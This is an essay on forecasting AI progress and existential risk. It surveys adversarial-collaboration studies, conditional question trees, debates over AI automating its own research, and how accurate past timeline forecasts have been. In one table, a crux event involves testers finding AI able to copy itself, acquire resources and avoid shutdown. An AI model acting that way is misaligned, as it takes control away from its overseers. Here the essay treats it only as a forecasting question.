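Their disagreement is 0.265 today. It would be 0.345 if the crux event happened and 0.177 if it didn't, so the value of discrimination is 0.058, or 22 per cent of their present disagreement. In percentage points, they can expect the gap to fall from 19 to about 16. A positive value makes the question a "convergent" crux. If the value is negative, the crux is "divergent", and the pair should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

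The formula implies that if Alma and Bruno agreed on how likely the crux event was, they could never expect learning whether it happened to bring them closer. Suppose that Alma also gave the event a 10 per cent chance. Her forecast is 20 per cent today and would be 35 per cent if the event happened, so it would have to be 18.3 per cent if it didn't. The gap between her and Bruno would have a 10 per cent chance of being 31 points and a 90 per cent chance of being 17.7 points, which averages 19 points, the same as today. Other consistent numbers give the same average or a larger one, and the expected disagreement can't shrink on the institute's logarithmic scale either.

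Two people can expect to converge only if they already make different predictions about the crux, the earlier event that could change their minds. In the institute's earlier persuasion tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments, which makes it less likely that the next few years will settle the argument about AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find the best cruxes through what it called an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. It recruited eleven "sceptics", who had given AI less than a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and eleven "concerned" experts, whom it expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

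The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. As in the tournament, this event differs from the singularity, but many of the arguments apply to both.

For eight weeks they debated online and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

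The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics had little to do with that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that the groups misunderstood each other, because each could list the other's main arguments quite accurately. They admit that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. Persuasion was also less likely because the institute had chosen sceptics who had kept their forecasts below 1 per cent throughout the earlier tournament, even after hearing similar arguments.

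The table gives the median answers to five of the questions. In each cell the concerned group's figure comes first and the sceptics' second. (The institute worked out the last column from the other answers, and took each median separately, so the rows don't add up exactly.)

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
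| An AI system creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | 20.7% / 0.1% |
| The computing power needed for leading results falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% | 23.1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% |

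The best convergent crux was the one about copying and shutdown, which depended on a verdict by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. The institute calculated this crux's value for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic, "Blake", put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and the concerned participant, "Yael", put it at 22.9 per cent. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent if the testers found these abilities and fall to 19.4 per cent if they didn't. Blake's would barely change if they found them.

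Blake and Yael could therefore expect this question to close only about 5 per cent of their disagreement, or roughly one percentage point out of nearly 23. As with Alma and Bruno, bad news would widen their disagreement. They could still expect to converge because they thought the testers would probably find nothing, which would make Yael a little less worried.

The second and third questions in the table are the closest to Good's intelligence explosion. Participants treated a 100-fold gain in efficiency within a month as a sign that AI was improving itself, since it is hard to see how people could achieve that. Such a gain would have made both groups more worried, but neither thought it likely.

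Several popular topics were not cruxes. Growth of 4 per cent a year in America, for example, would not have changed either group's median forecast. Many participants thought such growth had little to do with AI risk, or pointed out that America had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would have followed alignment researchers, and the sceptics would have followed other superforecasters. Most sceptics said it would make no difference to them if alignment researchers changed their minds, so the question about those researchers was the most divergent of all. One typical pair could expect the answer to increase their disagreement by about 10 per cent.

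This is a poor sort of crux for an outsider, who still has to find out why those people changed their minds.

Perhaps there are better questions that nobody thought of, but the sceptics' low starting point limited how much any question could achieve. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising it to 1 per cent, because a higher chance would put her average future forecast above 0.1 per cent. The main question also covered the 70 years after the last near-term question would be answered, so either side could expect plenty of time for things to change.

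### Agreement about the machines, but not about what follows

Near the end of the project, the institute asked about powerful AI, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. Sceptics and concerned participants nearly agreed on this question, although their forecasts of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The median sceptic gave powerful AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88 per cent.

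The institute also asked in what year, if ever, AI would displace humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To count as displacement, AI would need at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

So the median sceptic expected AI that is better than people at nearly all thinking work, and then at least another 350 years in which people would still be in charge. When the institute asked why, the sceptics gave several reasons:

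- The last 5 per cent of tasks may be both important and stubborn, as the last few problems with self-driving cars have been.
- Power over the physical world needs robots as well as intelligence, and physical skills have proved harder to automate.
- AI may run short of the data it needs to match people in every field.
- People may build powerful AI and then not use it widely, because it costs too much or because they decide not to. The median sceptic gave this a 20 per cent chance by 2100, compared with 4 per cent in the other group.

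These are mostly reasons for a delay, and a delay from 2100 to 2450 is a long one. I doubt that anyone had a detailed picture of the 25th century in mind, and several participants said their long-range forecasts were very rough. The exact year matters less than the fact that one group expected human control to end within a few decades and the other did not expect it to end for centuries, if ever.

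The groups were just as far apart on explosive growth. The institute asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15 per cent in any year up to 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43 per cent and the sceptics' was 2 per cent. The lowest probability given by anyone in the concerned group was 15 per cent, which was higher than any sceptic's answer.

A survey that asked these 22 people only for the date of AGI would have missed nearly all of their disagreement. They differed mainly over whether capable machines, once they exist, would quickly produce still better ones, and over how soon anyone would hand them real work and power. The sample was small, though, and the institute had chosen people for their views about catastrophe. Other experts, including many in the surveys of AI researchers, do disagree about when capable machines will arrive.

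### Trees of conditions

The participants in the adversarial collaboration had to think of cruxes while arguing with each other. In a separate project, reported in *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for cruxes by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked for the chance that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewee then had to name an event that was at least 10 per cent likely to happen by an early date such as 2030 and would raise that chance a lot. Next, the interviewer asked her to imagine that the event had happened and to name a later one that would raise the chance again. After two or three steps, the answers formed a tree, with one path along which the danger grew and a branch at each step for the case where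 the event did not happen.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, then gave the probabilities needed to calculate the value of information. For comparison, they rated ten of the AI questions with the most forecasters on two public websites.

Of the 13 interview questions in this comparison, nine scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, the average difference was larger but not statistically significant.

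The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. The forecasters judged the answer to be worth 6.3 per cent as much as knowing for certain whether extinction would happen. Another good question was whether AI systems would take away people's ordinary powers, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for over a year. Kapor and Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test is one of the most carefully written questions in the field, but it scored 0.27 per cent, which means these forecasters expected to learn almost nothing about extinction from the answer.

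The comparison makes the interviews look somewhat better than they should, because people rarely choose questions on public websites for what the answers would tell them about something else. The Turing bet might also do better if the main question were about the singularity rather than extinction. With only eight raters, most of them sceptical about AI risk, a couple of unusual opinions could have changed the ranking. The method also takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews with one or two questions each, and perhaps help from language models.

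Anyone can answer the best of these questions on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where forecasters estimate how likely the main event is if the earlier event happens and if it doesn't. Nobody seems to have built a similar tree for the date of the singularity. The closest thing is a list of the points on which experts' predicted dates depend.

### Three disagreements about timing

People who think present methods are enough to produce human-level AI tend to give earlier dates than people who think another breakthrough is needed. Field's interviewees were split on whether one is needed.

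It is hard to say what would change the doubters' minds. For example, today's systems learn a great deal in training but mostly can't build up skills on the job as a new employee does. If a company fixed this next year, optimists would say present methods had been enough, while doubters would say this was the breakthrough they had been asking for. The doubters in the adversarial collaboration were more specific. Two of them said they would revise their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do, because they expected only limited gains from reading text.

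The next disagreement is about whether AI research will speed itself up. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on this with people from AI companies, universities, government and elsewhere. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that the participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would go. They describe four:

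- *Explosion.* AI does a growing share of the research. It makes the work 20 per cent more productive at first, then 10 times, then 100 times, and removes each new obstacle before it can slow things down for long.
- *Fizzle.* AI again takes over more and more of the research, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next one, and progress levels off.
- *Bottleneck.* AI automates some parts of the research completely, such as writing code, but never manages others. These limit the speed of the whole.
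- *Expanding pie.* Whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress needs something new that only people can do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain at the centre of it.

People who expect an explosion and people who expect a fizzle can agree about every task that AI will automate in the next two years but disagree about how much the automated work will achieve.

Finally, people disagree about how quickly better AI would change anything outside the laboratories. Some of the workshop's participants thought it obvious that a system able to do AI research would soon be good at most other things. Others thought it would need a lot of data from each new field, and AI companies have that data for their own work but not for running a hospital or a steel mill.

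Toner and colleagues trace this to two narrower questions that researchers can investigate: how much data a system needs to learn a new task, and how far a field depends on experiments that must be done in sequence. A chemist can't plan her tenth experiment until she has seen the result of the ninth, and a much cleverer chemist would still have to wait for the reaction to finish. Simulations and automated laboratories could shorten the wait in some fields, but nobody knows how many.

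The 2450 sceptics are at the slow end of this last disagreement. Someone who shares their view could see AI take over its own development in 2030 and still not expect a singularity in her lifetime.

### What has happened since

The second disagreement should be the easiest to settle, because AI companies already use AI to do AI research. At the time of the CSET workshop, the evidence was mostly anecdotal. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another had used it to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models.

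In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude, supervised by people, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. But Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

The 26 per cent is Anthropic's figure for its own product, based on ratings made by its own models. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to remove half of the time. In practice, AI also speeds up work that people lead, and the share of work it leads may not match the share of time it saves. Even if the figure is exactly right, it is compatible with more than one of the views above, because someone who expects an explosion should not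 have expected the pace to double yet, and someone who expects a bottleneck never expected it to double.

The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. If the rise continued for another six months, Claude would be leading most of the work. But people hand over the easiest work first, so the share would also rise quickly at first if AI were about to reach tasks it can't do.

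Kirgis and colleagues tested those harder tasks more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). In two cases, they gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had come up with the questions rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

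This fits what interviewees in earlier studies predicted, that AI would master the engineering before learning to judge which results are worth having. There were only two cases, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, a few years earlier many people had doubted that AI could do the engineering, so an optimist can reasonably count the trial as progress.

The September 2026 paper by Hinton, Bengio and others on the possibility of an intelligence explosion mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. If that happens, it will rule out the most pessimistic views about present methods. But an extrapolation assumes the trend will continue, which is what the two sides disagree about.

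### Why new data can suit both sides

Toner and colleagues argue that this is a general problem, not bad luck with the first few results. The workshop's participants fell roughly into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards AI far beyond human ability, and the other expected slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in important ways. Each view gives its holders a reason to treat unwelcome evidence as temporary.

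Their example for the slow view is that AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, which most office workers find simple. Someone who expects slow progress could call this a sign of limited general intelligence. A person who expects fast progress could answer that the software connecting the model to the computer was poor, and that the model would catch up as soon as somebody improved it.

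If AI takes over more and more research tasks, that would also fit both views. People who expect fast progress will say that it is speeding up the automation of the remaining tasks. People who expect slow progress will say that the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so AI is only approaching its limit sooner. Until AI reaches a limit, its progress won't show whether there is one.

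Neither side is necessarily being dishonest. Evidence should change someone's mind only to the extent that one view predicted it better than the other. In symbols,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | fast view) / P(evidence | slow view)

A hypothetical forecaster thinks the fast and slow views are equally likely, then learns that AI now leads half of the research at a large company. If this had a 90 per cent chance of happening by then under the fast view and a 75 per cent chance under the slow view, the ratio of the two chances is 1.2, so her confidence in the fast view should rise only from 50 to about 55 per cent.

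The measured pace of progress might double and stay at that level for a year without any unusual increase in the company's computing power. If the chance of this was 60 per cent under the fast view and 10 per cent under the slow view, the ratio is 6, and her confidence should rise to about 86 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the pace of progress is a better crux than the share of work that AI does. People who hold the two views would predict a similar share but quite different paces.

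Earlier events can test experts' views only if the experts state their probabilities beforehand. Afterwards, those who expect slow progress can too easily say they had always expected one good year, and those who expect fast progress can too easily blame a disappointing year on a shortage of chips.

Toner and colleagues recommend collecting more data, and some of the indicators they suggest would separate the views fairly well. If AI companies kept having to invent new kinds of work for their researchers, that would support the expanding pie view. If AI systems needed less and less data to learn each new task, it would be harder to argue that their abilities will stay inside the laboratory. Some companies already measure the fall in computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which is one way to track the pace of progress. However, most of this information is private, so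 outsiders depend largely on what the companies choose to publish.

The most informative evidence may also come late. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder of tasks that rises from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting the direction of a whole programme. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warn that there may be little sign of progress there until shortly before AI can do everything. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next. This would give some warning, provided that the upper rungs are no further apart than the lower ones.

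## How accurate have past forecasts about advanced AI been?

Since the 1950s, people have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so we can check how accurate those forecasts were, even though clear evidence about the last steps to automated research may come late.

### The dates of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The three best-known writers on the singularity all committed themselves to dates.

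| Forecaster | What he expected | By when | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | The end of the twentieth century | Missed |
| Vinge | The technical means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Arguable |
| Vinge | Superhuman intelligence itself | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | A computer that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
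| Kurzweil | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was, but "more probable than not" could mean 55 per cent. Someone who says 55 per cent expects to be wrong almost half the time, so this one miss doesn't show that Good's estimate was unreasonable.

Vinge's prediction that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist by 2023 is harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-4 that year. His supporters can say he was right if scaling up similar methods eventually produces superhuman intelligence, but he was wrong if it takes a new breakthrough. He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

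Kurzweil's Turing test forecast will be the easiest to check, because he and Kapor wrote rules for the test. The result will be only weak evidence about his forecast of a singularity in 2045, though, since a machine could pass as human for two hours without being able to improve itself.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much larger sample than three famous men's predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had searched the literature back to the 1950s and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

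Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they named a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. He had to guess what some phrases meant. For example, "within thirty years", written in 2000, gives 2015 if read as a range and 2030 if read as a deadline.

Predictions often differed by fifty years, so many of them must be badly wrong whatever happens. However, in about a third (34 of 95), the predicted date for AI was 16 to 25 years away. A popular explanation is that a date about 20 years away is close enough to make a researcher's work look important, but too distant for anyone to prove her wrong during her career. Armstrong and Sotala consider the clustering weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

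Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012. Their dates had been about as far ahead as those in the other predictions, which is a reason to distrust newer predictions. But until human-level AI arrives, a predicted date can fail only by being too early, so any list of failures will make forecasters look too optimistic.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected forecasters to do badly. Research on expertise suggests that people judge best when they repeat similar tasks and quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody who forecasts human-level AI gets such practice. Forecasting is also harder if AI needs new insight rather than just hard work. Managers can often estimate how long a large but familiar job will take, but mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many AI forecasters calculated when computers would match the brain's processing power, without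 showing that faster hardware would be enough to produce human-level AI.

### Do people predict AI for their own lifetimes?

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. Their predicted dates roughly matched the years when they would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, later turned this into the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before they die. *IEEE Spectrum*'s editorial made much the same accusation against believers in the singularity.

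Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that advanced AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

A second test gave the same result. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive around their own eightieth birthday, a 30-year-old would expect it in 50 years and a 60-year-old in 20, so older people would predict shorter waits. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

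Many forecasters did expect to live to see human-level AI, but that is hardly surprising. Anyone under fifty who says "20 years" probably does.

### A misread spreadsheet

The most quoted result of the 2012 study was that experts did no better than anyone else. Of 62 predictions by supposed experts, 21 put advanced AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 by supposed non-experts. The two sets of predictions looked almost identical overall.

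AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* found that this comparison was based on a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The dataset had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than on something else, such as a model or a philosophical argument. As a result, Good, Kurzweil and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison.

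Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' actual fields.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

So the groups did differ, although some were very small. The difference doesn't show that the experts were more accurate, since none of their predictions had come true.

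AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, summaries of surveys and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and by adding some missing predictions, which left 65. Predictions made before and after 2000 still gave about the same wait. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, which all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance only 1.6 per cent of the time (0.5⁶).

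### Optimists are more likely to make predictions

The differences between groups could come from knowledge or from selection. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people are more likely to enter a field if they think it will soon succeed.

Suppose six equally well-informed students expect human-level AI in 2030, 2040, 2050, 2070, 2090 and 2110. Their median is 2060. If only the first three become AI researchers, a survey of the field will find a median of 2040, even though those three know nothing that the others don't.

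AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that, among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside these fields who weren't futurists. The last figure comes from only six people. AI Impacts concludes that selection probably makes experts' dates too early by decades, but says that AGI researchers might simply know more.

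People who volunteer public predictions are also unusual. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, as one would expect if people like to publicise their more surprising opinions. In the 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most of them apparently were right not to expect human-level AI by 2014. These respondents outnumber the known public forecasters from before 1980 by about ten to one, but Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as one prediction.

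A book's subject can also lead its writer to leave out a late prediction. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten writers who each describe the world of 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it, so a collection of their predictions will include only the early ones.

Adding twenty years to every AGI researcher's forecast would still be risky. Selection effects may have made their dates too early, but since 2022 many forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress.

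### What the tournament got wrong

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament also made forecasts about the next few years. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on difficult tests, and the table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

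| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On average, experts had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters had given them 9.7 per cent.

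All four results came about because language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to a single test than to four independent ones. That test favours the experts by somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1. Treating the results as independent and multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities would give about 65 to 1, which would overstate the evidence for the experts.

Across all subjects, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on some questions about green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

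Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that continued the trend.

The institute had hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

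The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts may be repeating the mistake of underestimating AI progress. In 2026, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating it. The superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts on at least one measure. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expect AI to succeed at 80 per cent of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

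### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors, is unusually easy to check because it gives many figures for particular months. In early 2026 they graded their own predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The AI 2027 forecasters measured how fast the world was moving compared with their scenario. For example, the scenario, published in April 2025, predicted that the leading AI companies would reach valuations of $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months instead of two, so on this measure the world moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

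Other measures gave very different results:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, they expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5 per cent.
- The length of coding task that AI can complete with 80 per cent success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error.
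- AI sped up AI research less than they had predicted, mostly because they now think they overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025.

Overall, they put progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Seven of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first to keep that subject from dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent.

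The scenario's most dramatic stage, when AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, spans 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the stage would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so the stage would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

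The forecasters graded their own predictions and had an interest in scoring well, although they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. So far they have graded only the easier predictions, those for 2025. These were mostly about better products and more money, so getting them right is weak evidence that AI will take over its own development.

Since the grading, the companies' revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario's predictions, according to a comment by a member of the grading team on the blog Second Thoughts. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion a year in 2026. In August, Reuters cited a source who said that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

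### Too slow and too fast at once

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, which described year by year how he expected AI to develop up to 2026, erred in both directions. He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that largely failed to appear. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the forecast as remarkably accurate, though the piece was written to promote his next scenario.

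The AI Digest survey, whose respondents mostly expected human-level machines soon, had a similar mixture of results for 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened:

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
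| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

People might underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its effects on the world because doing well on a test is easier than changing an industry. Benchmarks have clear right answers, and developers can train a system until it does well on them. To change an industry, a system also has to work reliably in messy conditions and be deployed, which takes longer. RAND's 1964 panel overestimated AI's effects in its forecast about office and service jobs.

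Errors about when AI will arrive and how quickly it will change the economy can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects human-level AI in 2045 and a transformed economy five years later. If the AI arrives in 2032 but the economy takes 18 years to change, her forecast of a transformed economy in 2050 will be right, even though she was 13 years off about both the arrival of AI and the time the economy took to change.

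But the pattern of test scores beating forecasts and real effects falling short is not reliable. SWE-bench Verified scores rose more slowly than people expected, while revenue, a real effect, grew much faster than expected. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on real effects to extrapolate from.

One wrong assumption can spoil an otherwise good forecast. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when AI would transform the world estimated how much computing power developers would buy and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount they needed. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which found that she was close on spending and on the price of computing. However, she had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, and the retrospective puts the true figure at 200 per cent. That error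 alone would have made her dates much too late, because five years of improvement at 30 per cent makes algorithms about 3.7 times as efficient, while five years at 200 per cent makes them 243 times as efficient.

### From a few years to a few decades

In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A possible explanation is that someone can expect high benchmark scores and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters.

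A few years without a singularity can't settle much either. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 4 per cent chance of starting in any given year, and another gives it 0.5 per cent. Over 25 years, the first forecaster's chance adds up to 64 per cent and the second's to 12 per cent. But both expect the next three years to pass without it, with probabilities of 88 and 98.5 per cent. If it doesn't start in those years, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only about 1.1 to 1.

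Very few studies have followed forecasts for decades. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score. Even a precise forecast may be hard to check if it depends on statistics that people no longer collect.

One exception is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 of the chance of various events within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage in the short run.

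This gives some support to the idea that if knowledge of a subject helps people forecast five years ahead, it may still help at 25. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions about things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Few countries build nuclear weapons in any decade, for example, and those that do need years to prepare. AI changes much faster, and an intelligence explosion would break the trends that careful forecasters rely on.

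The tournament's zero correlation is a reason not to single out one forecaster to trust about 2100 just because she did well up to 2025. But the correlation covers only three years, and more of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent.

### Forecasters with something to gain

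As some of Field's interviewees pointed out, AI companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. Forecasters on both sides also have reputations to protect. An academic who has spent years calling AI overrated would find it embarrassing to change her mind, and so would a writer who is famous for predicting an intelligence explosion.

A forecaster's stake in a prediction doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to ask for a date and a clear definition, so that the forecaster can lose something by being wrong. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which is only months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6 per cent, using its own more precise definition. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but said that a more precise one with earlier milestones would have been better. Without such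 milestones, outsiders can't easily check before the deadline whether the forecast is on course.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Full independence is hard to achieve because the people who know most about unreleased systems work for the companies that build them. Even Epoch AI wrote its account of the 2025 survey with the AI Futures Project, whose view of AI the survey was partly meant to track.

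### When a forecast changes the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. If investors believe that AGI is five years away, they may pay for data centres that bring it closer. Similarly, Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, came true partly because chip companies believed it and used it as a target.

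A warning can make the event it predicts less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60 per cent chance by 2035 if governments leave it alone and 20 per cent if they restrict it, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance of restrictions. Her overall forecast is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20, or 50 per cent. If publishing it alarms people so much that the chance of restrictions rises to three in four, the chance of AGI by 2035 falls to 30 per cent. If AGI then doesn't arrive by 2035, critics may say she exaggerated, even though her warning reduced the chance that it would.

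She can partly protect herself by publishing the 60 and the 20 as well as the 50. Readers could then judge her by the forecast for whichever policy governments chose. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because governments can use them to see what difference a decision might make. But only one of the two forecasts can be tested, because nobody will see what would have happened under the other policy.

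## Can forecasters be rewarded for accuracy before the outcome is known?

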